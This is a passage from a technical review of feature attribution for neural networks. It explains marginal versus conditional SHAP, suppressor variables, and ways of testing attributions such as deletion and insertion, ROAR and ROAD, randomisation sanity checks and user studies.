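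They also tested how finely an explainer can divide an image. A function added up the brightness of the face in a photograph of an astronaut, with some noise, and a regression had to recover the face from 300 masked copies. Accuracy was high with few segments, dropped rapidly from about 150 segments and collapsed towards zero around 300. Finer segments make the message longer. If the face covers a tenth of the picture, identifying its segments takes 26 bits with 60 segments and 137 bits with 300. However, at 300 segments the regression also has as many unknowns as equations, so ordinary algebra explains much of the collapse.

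### How far the query limits apply

The limits depend on noise, and a trained network usually has almost none because it returns the same output for the same input. As σ approaches zero, the formula allows unlimited information per query, and the lower bounds on the number of queries disappear. Karakaya and Ercetin therefore count the misfit of the linear model as noise and treat it as Gaussian. They justify the Gaussian assumption as the worst case, which gives a lower bound on how much information the channel can carry. But proving that too few queries must fail requires an upper bound, since real misfit follows a pattern that a better decoder might learn.

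In their experiments with curved functions, both the sparse and the dense regression kept making errors even without noise, however strong the signal was. These errors reflect a limit of linear decoders. A decoder that allowed for interactions between features might do better, just as four runs were enough to determine everything in the three-input example.

The theory also simplifies by letting total information grow in proportion to the number of queries. This makes the limits too generous, because repeated queries about one explanation give overlapping information. Suppose a single score has a standard normal prior and each query measures it with σ = 0.1. The first query gives 3.3 bits, and a hundred queries together give only 6.6. Learning 6 bits takes 41 queries, while the proportional bound requires only 2. Chugh and colleagues prove a similar limit for EAGLE, whose total information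 grows at most with the logarithm of the number of queries. The simulation with 12 features avoids this problem because it estimates the total information directly.

That estimate also mixes two kinds of information. In the simulation, a query that keeps all 12 features on provides 3.8 bits about the sum of the two nonzero scores, but none about which features have those scores. These bits shouldn't count towards the 6.04 bits needed to identify the two features. The theory explains well why fine-grained explanations need more queries, but its thresholds aren't precise enough to certify an explanation of a real network.

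### A narrow interval around the wrong quantity

Even a perfect interval for sampling error assumes a particular definition of the score. In the three-input example, x3 has a SHAP value of −0.083 if coin tosses replace absent features and 0 if zeros replace them. With enough queries, an explainer can narrow the interval around either value to ±0.001. The two intervals don't overlap, and neither accounts for the choice of baseline.

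Knowing a score exactly may also not be enough to answer the user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues describe two networks for which the same feature has a score of exactly 1, although raising the feature raises one network's output and lowers the other's. The error bar has zero width in both cases, yet an applicant who reads the score as advice to raise their income could be wrong.

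## Whether scores describe the model or the data

Two programs can compute different exact Shapley values for the same network and input because they replace absent features differently. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains, marginal removal averages the output over every case in the dataset, after setting the known features to their values in the input. Conditional removal averages only over the cases in which those features already have those values. The two methods give the same scores when the features are independent, as in the three-input example, but Sarpong and Commey note that the scores otherwise differ.

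Some papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but most software computes marginal ones. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, warns that using marginal averages instead can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

### A network with a duplicated input

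The network f(x) = x1 has two inputs, x1 and its exact copy x2, which are both 1 or both −1 with equal probability. Its output at (1,1) is 1, and its average output is 0.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Someone who knows that x2 = 1 can infer that x1 = 1, and conditional removal gives x2 credit for this. The Shapley values are (1, 0) with marginal removal and (0.5, 0.5) with conditional removal.

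Supporters of marginal removal argue that a feature the function ignores should get a score of 0. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that (1, 0) is the only possible answer here for a method that meets this requirement and satisfies completeness. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that in a linear model, a feature with a coefficient of 0 gets a marginal score of 0 but can get a nonzero conditional score if it is correlated with other features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, it got a nonzero conditional score even though it was not an input to the model, and the other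 features' scores shrank.

The argument for conditional removal is that marginal removal runs the network on impossible inputs. With x1 fixed at 1 and x2 drawn independently, half of the queries are (1,−1), which never occurs. This does no harm for f. A second network, h(x) = 6x1 − 5x2, gives the same output as f on every input that can occur, so no amount of data could distinguish them. But the marginal scores of h at (1,1) are (6,−5), while its conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5), the same as for f. Kolek and colleagues say such queries fall in "undeveloped" regions of the model, where training has not shaped its behaviour.

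But that behaviour can matter. If x1 and x2 come from two temperature sensors and the second fails, the network may actually receive (1,−1). Then f would still output 1, but h would output 11. Only the marginal scores reveal this risk.

Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's features to their average values in order of score. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal score. This result is almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the log-odds change when the feature is reset.

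The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. But when the researchers switched to a regression that spreads its weights more evenly, marginal scores also divided credit among correlated genes. They conclude that marginal scores suit questions about a particular model and conditional scores suit questions about the process that generated the data.

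### Suppressors and the call for a formal definition

Haufe and colleagues think that both versions leave out the most important question, which is what makes a score correct. They list three common uses of scores: checking models and their data, making scientific discoveries, and deciding what to change to get a different outcome. They argue that all three require the statistical association property, which means that any feature a method gives a significant score must be statistically associated with the target, the quantity the network was trained to predict. This property is only a minimum requirement for correctness.

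Most popular methods can assign importance to a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps the network remove noise from another feature. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading.

The smallest example has a target Z and a distractor D, both fair bits. The network takes X1 = Z + D and X2 = D as inputs and computes X1 − X2, which recovers Z exactly. X2 alone carries 0 bits about Z. X1 alone carries 0.5 bits, because it reveals Z when it is 0 or 2 but not when it is 1. Together they carry 1 bit. Learning X1 first gives each feature 0.5 bits, while learning X2 first gives X1 the whole bit. The Shapley values of mutual information average these two orders, giving 0.75 bits to X1 and 0.25 to X2. The suppressor X2 therefore still gets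 credit when scores are measured in bits.

The scores for single decisions vary more:

| Input (X1, X2) | Output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

With marginal removal, the suppressor gets all the credit whenever X1 = 1, and its scores over the four inputs are on average as large as those of X1. Conditional removal gives the suppressor no credit when X1 alone determines the output, but half the credit for the other two inputs.

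Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a version with normally distributed noise. If the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, the best linear model gives the suppressor −c·s1/s2 times the weight of the informative feature. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −1.01, so a gradient method would rank the suppressor slightly higher. Reducing s2 can make the ratio arbitrarily large in magnitude. Haufe and colleagues add that simple models have the same problem, since anyone can read these weights but they don't show which feature is related to the target.

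The sign of a suppressor's score is especially easy to misread. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their model, blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 130 implies a 99% probability of diabetes if C is 20 but less than 0.1% if C is 100, because the large breakfast already explains the high reading. Carbohydrate therefore tends to get a negative conditional score when its value is high. A careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

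### Benchmarks with known suppressors

Researchers can build datasets in which they know which features relate to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) did this for linear problems and found that many popular methods did poorly because they highlighted suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the approach to non-linear image problems, in which backgrounds of white noise, correlated noise or real photographs created the suppressors.

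One remedy replaces a linear model's weights with a pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output. In the example with bits, the pattern is 0.25 for X1 and 0 for X2. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies a similar conversion to local linear models such as LIME's. After extensive tuning, this method consistently did better than the others tested on *XAI-TRIS*. Another remedy is to remove correlations from the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares ways to do this, and only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence in a two-feature problem.

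These benchmarks count any credit given to a suppressor as a mistake, so they can test whether a method meets the definition but not whether the definition is right. The duplicated input example shows a drawback of the definition, because the pattern gives x1 and x2 equal scores even though the network never uses x2.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a test closer to ordinary practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

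If scores reveal such shortcuts, the watermark should score much higher for the first group than for the second, but the results were similar for all three groups. With all five attribution methods, the watermarked area scored about twice the image average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2–3%.

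Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how visually prominent something is, largely independently of the model. The experiment is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove that the network uses it as a shortcut, but weaker evidence for this broader conclusion. High watermark scores could still be faithful to the model. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may need to detect them to subtract them from the fur underneath, and a watermark may disturb the output of a network that has never seen one.

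Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high numbers. The networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermark's area a lower score when the watermark was present than when it was absent. One likely reason is that these methods compare pixels with zero or multiply by their values, and zero means white instead of black after inversion. This is a serious problem for reading the scores as a property of the picture, which hasn't changed.

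### The network does use the suppressor

The obvious reply to Haufe and colleagues is that the network's output, X1 − X2, depends on X2. Replacing X2 with its average of 0.5 raises the network's mean squared error from 0 to 0.25, so a developer who deleted X2 because it scored 0 would make the network less accurate. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they argue that many users need to know something else.

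They also question what "using a feature" means. Editing the recorded value of X2 changes the output, but if D changes in the world, X1 and X2 change together and the output stays the same. The network has used X2 to make its output independent of X2. Similarly, a hiring network that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be correcting another feature that sex distorts. A regulator needs to know which, but the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

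The statistical association property is also problematic because, in the earlier example of two random pixels that either match or differ, it requires a score of 0 for both, although together they determine the class. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. Unlike the two pixels, their own example, the product of two fair bits, doesn't show this, because learning that one bit is 1 raises the probability of a product of 1 from 1/4 to 1/2.

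The proposed solution, cc-Shapley, uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It measures the information a feature gives about the target when the other known features are set by intervention rather than observed. Setting X1 by hand breaks its link to Z and D, so X2 gives no information about Z and scores 0. If the pixels cause the class, setting one leaves the other informative, so both get credit.

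At (1,0) the cc-Shapley scores are 0.25 for X1 and 0 for X2. The conditional scores were 0.25 each, so X2, the suppressor, has lost its share without X1 gaining it, and completeness no longer holds. The method fits new models to predict the target, so it explains the target rather than a given network. It also needs the causal graph, which is rarely known. Martin and Haufe tested it on measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph is known, predicting the level of one of them, PKA. The cc-Shapley scores were closer than ordinary Shapley values to the results of analyzing each protein alone. This is encouraging, but it can't confirm the scores, because the single-protein results are incomplete.

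### Estimating the conditional distribution

The methods in earlier sections make different demands on the data:

| Method | What replaces an absent feature |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, Integrated Gradients | a baseline chosen by the user |
| KernelSHAP as usually run | independent draws from the data |
| SHAP as originally defined | draws that match the known features |
| L2X, SHAP-KL, the KL and information-gain games | nothing directly, but they need the output's distribution given the known features |
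| Rate-distortion explanation | noise, or realistic fill-ins |
| Information bottleneck attribution | independent Gaussian noise inside the network |

The third and fourth rows need conditional distributions, which are unknown for real data. The simplest estimate averages over examples that match the known features, but matches become rare as more features are known. If ten independent fair binary features are known, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains about one match on average. Another option is to assume that the features follow a normal distribution and use a standard formula to calculate the expected values of the missing ones. For images, Kolek and colleagues use a generative network to fill in the missing parts with realistic content.

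A surrogate model avoids fill-ins, so the original network runs only on real inputs. The surrogate is a second network that, like the predictor in REAL-X, learns from inputs with random parts hidden. Its target is the original network's output. If training minimises squared error, the ideal surrogate returns the original network's average output over all inputs that match the visible features, which is the conditional value.

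Errors in these estimates move credit between features. In the duplicated-input example, suppose the estimated correlation between x1 and x2 is ρ instead of 1. The expected output given x2 = 1 is then ρ, and the scores are (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2). With ρ = 0.8 they are (0.6, 0.4), and with ρ = 0 they are the marginal scores. The scores add up to 1 for any ρ, so checking completeness can't reveal the error. The same error has a larger effect on the network h, whose scores become (1.6, −0.6), because imperfect fill-ins include some impossible inputs. A surrogate would avoid this, since f and h give the same outputs on real inputs, but it has its own errors.

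More data usually makes the scores more accurate, although no estimator is reliably best. Watson and colleagues compared five ways of filling in missing features in a simulation with four correlated inputs, where they could calculate the correct entropy-based scores. Most methods approached those scores as the sample grew, and those that modelled how features depend on each other tended to do better when correlations were strong. Chen and colleagues found that strong correlations also slow the calculation, because estimates based on a sample of feature subsets converge more slowly.

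### What information theory and uncertainty can settle

Mutual information depends only on how often each combination of inputs and outputs occurs. On real data, f, h and a network that reads only x2 all produce the same combinations, so no measure based on these frequencies can distinguish them. If x1 and x2 are drawn independently, however, x1 carries 1 bit about the output of f and x2 carries none. Information theory can therefore describe either the model or the data, depending on the input distribution used.

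It can also separate facts that a single score combines. For each feature, one can report the information it carries alone and the information it adds once the other feature is known:

| Feature | Bits alone | Bits added to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy of a duplicated input | 1 | 0 |
| X1, the noisy signal | 0.5 | 1 |
| X2, the suppressor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either of the two pixels | 0 | 1 |

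Two numbers, the information a feature carries on its own and the information it adds to other features, are enough to distinguish a redundant feature from one that is useful only in combination. They don't distinguish a suppressor from a genuine interaction, because in both cases the feature is uninformative alone but informative in combination. The difference is causal, and observed frequencies generally don't determine it.

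Epistemic uncertainty is instead useful for detecting queries that the data can't support. The members of an ensemble containing f, h and a network that uses only x2 give the same output at (1,1), but at (1,−1) they output 1, 11 and −1. Large disagreement on the altered inputs is a good reason to distrust marginal scores as a description of the data. Agreement is a weaker reason to trust them, because training can push every member towards the same arbitrary solution, as ridge regression did with correlated features in experiments by Marx and colleagues.

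Neither theory determines which question a user should ask. An applicant who wants to know how a different entry on the form would change the bank network's output needs to know about the function, including its output for unusual combinations of entries. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease needs to know about the data, and may want a gene to receive credit even if the network doesn't use it. Finding out whether changing a feature would change the real outcome, such as the risk of default or the course of the disease, requires causal knowledge that the network and its training data usually can't provide.

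## How scores can be tested without a known right answer

Even when researchers have decided what a score should describe, they don't know the correct scores for a real network, and they disagree about what to accept as evidence instead. Supporters of axioms rely on proofs, partly because they distrust experiments on altered inputs. Researchers who start from information theory mostly run such experiments, removing high-scored features to see whether the network's decision changes. Those who explain uncertainty often do the same but measure changes in the uncertainty instead of the prediction. Sceptics test whether the scores help people predict what the network will do.

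### Removing features in order of score

A deletion test removes features in order from the highest score to the lowest and records the network's output after each step. An insertion test starts from an input made only of replacement values and restores the features in the same order. If the scores are good, the area under the output curve is small for deletion and large for insertion. Sarpong and Commey point out that these tests require only the network, with no correct answers from people.

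In the three-input example at (1,1,0), SHAP ranks the features x1, x2, x3. With coin tosses for the removed features, we can compare this order with one that puts x2 first:

| Features removed or restored | Deletion, x1 first | Deletion, x2 first | Insertion, x1 first | Insertion, x2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
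| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |

The insertion test gives a better result when x1 is ranked first, while the deletion test gives the same result for both orders. Both tests use only the ranking, so multiplying the score of x1 by 100 wouldn't change either result.

The replacement values can determine which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network and found that the deletion test's ranking of methods changed greatly with the choice of replacement. They prove that this happens even for linear models. For example, with f = 3x1 + x2 at (1,4), setting x1 to 0 changes the output by 3 and setting x2 to 0 changes it by 4, so the best feature ranking puts x2 first, as the gradient times the input does. If the same amount of noise is added to either feature instead, the effect is three times as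 large for x1, so the best feature ranking puts x1 first, as the plain gradient does.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but this stability came from a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the test favours methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues want replacement values that remove information while keeping the image similar to the training data, and no existing choice they tested did both well. They propose generating a replacement image for which the network's second-to-last layer outputs zero, which improves the trade-off but does not eliminate it.

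A method can also optimise directly for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises its ranking for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so a good result on those curves is weak evidence of any other merit. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a related point about Value Zeroing, which zeroes features and measures the effect on a language model's prediction. In theory, Value Zeroing should set the upper limit on these tests because it measures the same kind of change. That limit is doubtful when features are redundant, because the effects of removing them one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together.

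### Retraining after removal

After a removal, the output may fall because of lost information or just because the picture looks unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the features of every training and test example.
2. Replace the top-scored share, such as 30%, with a fixed value.
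3. Train a new network on the altered training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.

A larger fall in accuracy means a better result. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share removed. They also tested a ranking on artificial data that removed the uninformative features first. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

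ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can differ from what the original network used. For example, the earlier network f(x) = x1 uses only x1, even though x2 is an exact copy. If x1 is removed, a retrained network can use x2 instead and lose no accuracy, so the test would rate a correct attribution as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature has been removed.

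Some methods with good axioms scored poorly in early ROAR tests. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that Integrated Gradients did poorly at finding the pixels that mattered, and concludes that benchmarks are necessary even for methods that satisfy axioms. Using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues, who developed InputIBA, found that a network could lose 70% of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP or guided backpropagation and still regain its original accuracy.

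### When the mask gives away the label

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed area. The same kind of leakage affects L2X and other learned selectors, but here it distorts the test.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, one white and one black. The class is "left" if the white pixel is on the left and "right" otherwise, with equal probability. A sensible attribution highlights the white pixel, which ROAR replaces before retraining the network. If the replacement is grey, its position still reveals the class, so the retrained network is always right and the attribution gets the worst possible result. If the replacement is black, every picture becomes entirely black, so accuracy falls to 50% and the same attribution gets the best possible result.

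Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, express this with mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the picture after replacement. Then

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test is meant to measure, the information in the remaining pixel values. The next is the information in the mask alone. The last is the part of the mask's information about the class that the altered picture doesn't reveal. In our example, the terms are:

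| Replacement | Remaining values | Mask | Hidden part of the mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Black | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The leakage is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 images. With masks from one attribution method, it identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

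Their correction, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to find. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, then adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

To see whether this made the results more consistent, they ranked eight attribution methods by removing the highest-scored pixels first and again by removing the lowest-scored first. They also compared the rankings with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations.

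| Rankings compared | Fixed replacement | ROAD's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The correction also changed how individual methods ranked. Under the old procedure, Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad was the worst of four variants in one removal order and the best in the other. With ROAD's replacement, it was the best in both, so earlier rankings from ROAR may be unreliable. ROAD also omits retraining, which makes little difference after the correction. This cuts the time to test one method from 100 minutes to 42 seconds.

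A correlation of 0.59 still leaves considerable disagreement, and the test used one dataset and eight methods, all versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. Two removal orders can also share a bias, so consistency between them doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. They blurred attribution maps after computing them, without looking at the network or the picture again. By a standard theorem, this can't add information about the network. If A is the original map, Ã the blurred one, X the picture and Z the choice of network and attribution method, then

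I(Z;Ã|X) ≤ I(Z;A|X).

Blurring nevertheless improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. One reason is that scattered missing pixels are easier to infer from their neighbours than a solid missing block. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph using masks that did not depend on the network. A retrained network was right 71% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% of the time when they formed one randomly chosen rectangle.

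The experiment shows that a method can outperform others on these tests because its maps are smooth. It doesn't prove that blurred maps are worse. Blurring a noisy photograph adds no information, but it can bring each pixel closer to its true value, and the same may be true of noisy scores. The results for InputIBA fit this pattern. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did slightly better on ROAR than the information bottleneck methods, but the difference nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues smoothed InputIBA's maps.

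Another way to prevent leakage is to train one evaluation network on random masks and use it for every attribution method, as Jethani and colleagues do. They prove that the best possible attribution scores under their version of the insertion test are those that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their values for the full input. Their own method, SHAP-KL, is designed to do the same, so the choice of test favours one definition of a good score.

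### Scrambling the network

A much weaker requirement is that the scores depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the maps of scores before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from one trained normally. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't help anyone find faults in the network.

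In the three-input example, the gradient scores at (1,1,0) are (1,1,0), the same as a fake explanation that just copies the input. Changing the network to x3 AND (x1 OR x2) changes the gradient scores to (0,0,1) but leaves the fake explanation the same.

Only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested passed fully, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps whether the network was trained on real or shuffled labels. However, maps that looked alike sometimes differed clearly when compared numerically. The measures used include rank correlation and a measure of structural similarity between images, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

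The outcome also depends on the images. If an image contains one digit on an empty background, even a random network's map may outline the digit, because nothing else is there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore put two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from a random network's, so guided backpropagation passed this check after failing the original one. But it did badly in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), where its scores hardly changed when the true importance of the features changed.

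If a method's scores change when the network's weights change, that proves little about whether the scores are correct. Random scores generated from the weights would also change greatly whenever the weights did.

### Networks and data with known relevant features

Researchers can also build a task in which they know which features matter, but a trained network may solve it in an unexpected way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test based on the dataset's design would therefore have penalised an attribution that correctly ignored the centre.

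They avoid this problem by setting the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. To recognise a whole number N, it uses the function

I₍ₓ>ᵢ₎ = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

which is 1 when x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = N from the result for i = N − 1 leaves 1 only when x is N. For N = 5, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, while an input of 7 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors recognise the red, green and blue values of a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels.

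Deep SHAP found the right pixels in this network but gave some of them positive scores and others negative scores, even among nearby pixels of similar colour. Zhang and Li's team also added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, and found that ordinary removal tests became unreliable. They consider a method suspect if it fails their test, though a method that passes may still fail on other networks.

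The designers made every relevant pixel count equally when added to a plain background, which gives a natural correct answer that functions like the three-input example lack.

Tests that use planted shortcuts also need a control. In a 2019 case, relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers inferred that the network relied on it. But Clark and colleagues found that a watermark can stand out just as much when the network hasn't learned the shortcut. Even an edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar maps. A highlighted watermark is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the map differs for a network that hasn't learned the shortcut.

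For language models, Sun and colleagues chose questions on which a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training. The answer then reveals which source the model used. They asked how much the five highest scores reduce uncertainty about the source, testing five models on four datasets:

| Method | One contradictory document | Two documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% |
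| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% |

With one document, Integrated Gradients and attention weights left about 91% of the uncertainty in place, although both had done well on standard removal tests. All methods became less accurate as documents grew longer. With two long documents, ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. MechLight is the researchers' own method and has an advantage here, because it receives both competing answers when it selects which part of the model to use. The poor result for Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on that advantage.

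### Testing scores for uncertainty

An attribution of uncertainty needs different checks, because removing an important feature should make the network more certain. Schiller and colleagues assembled eight measures and applied them to the covariance scheme of Bley and colleagues, using data on wine quality and images of handwritten digits. The measures cover:

- correctness, by removing the top-scored features and tracking the uncertainty
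- consistency between repeated runs
- stability under small changes to the input
- how concentrated the scores are on a few features
- "conveyance", or whether uncertainty added to a feature reaches its score

One measure of conveyance is a feature's relative rise in the ranking, (old rank − new rank)/old rank, after its value is moved four standard deviations from its mean. A feature that moves from fourth place to first scores 0.75.

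The results on the wine data show why one measure is not enough. These are for networks with randomly dropped weights:

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between runs (higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
| Removal test (lower is better) | 0.891 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| Instability under small input changes (lower is better) | 35.3 | 4.9 | 172.8 |
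| Relative rise in rank (higher is better) | 0.695 | −0.501 | −2.011 |

The SHAP rankings from different runs had almost nothing in common, as theory predicts, because the covariance scheme isn't valid for sampled scores. Yet SHAP was only slightly worse on the removal test and looked by far the most stable under small changes. A researcher who used either of those measures alone would have missed the fault.

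When Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of patches in the digit images, every method ranked those patches lower, when they should have ranked higher. Either all the methods failed or inverting colours is a poor way to add uncertainty. The removal test has a similar weakness, because the replacement values can be unfamiliar to the network and make it less certain.

Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single measure is sufficient. They found almost no correlation between their two measures of conveyance, and interpret this as a sign that each captures a different aspect. It could equally mean that one of them is mostly noise. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and compare only versions of one scheme, with 100 test cases in each of five splits of the data.

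### Whether scores help people

A score can be faithful to the network without being useful to anyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between the two in a preregistered experiment with 200 people. Each participant saw jagged curves and had to predict whether an AI would label them A or B. The label depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted part of each curve, and its overlap with the correct stretch was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then judged 20 more without feedback.

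| Overlap with the right place | People | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Even with perfect maps, many people scored close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2) when overlap dropped from 100% to 70%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. A small gain on a faithfulness measure may therefore bring users no benefit.

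The researchers generated the curves and labels themselves instead of using a real network. This gave them unusually good control over correctness, but it means the study can't show how scores from any actual method would perform. The study also tested only errors of location.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 242 people learned to predict the decisions of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. In a related test, participants who received maps of visually prominent areas that had nothing to do with the classifier predicted its decisions less well than those who received no explanation.

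Many studies collect opinions instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the network's classification. Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test of ability. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the maps were completely correct, so users with faulty maps could not reliably tell how little they understood.

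Someone who can predict a network's output may still not know when to rely on it. Baer and colleagues did not measure reliance, but they summarise earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes made people follow the AI whether or not it was right, and sometimes reduced excessive reliance. When people classified birds with an AI's help, deliberately incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, particularly among non-experts. The radiologists' improvement with heat maps in 2024 is encouraging, but that study compared having maps with not having them, so it can't show that more faithful maps would have helped more.

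### Comparisons by other researchers

New methods usually perform best in the tests reported in the papers that introduce them. Schulz and colleagues noted in 2020 that the field had no standard benchmark, and their information bottleneck performed best in most of their own tests. Later results are more mixed. In the CoIBA paper's test on synthetic birds, the original bottleneck did worse than the best methods of other kinds. *AttributionLab* found it comparatively faithful for features that support a class, but that paper shares authors with the InputIBA paper. In a study by Demir and colleagues, physicians preferred it to Grad-CAM, but they judged how plausible the maps looked, which doesn't test what the network used.

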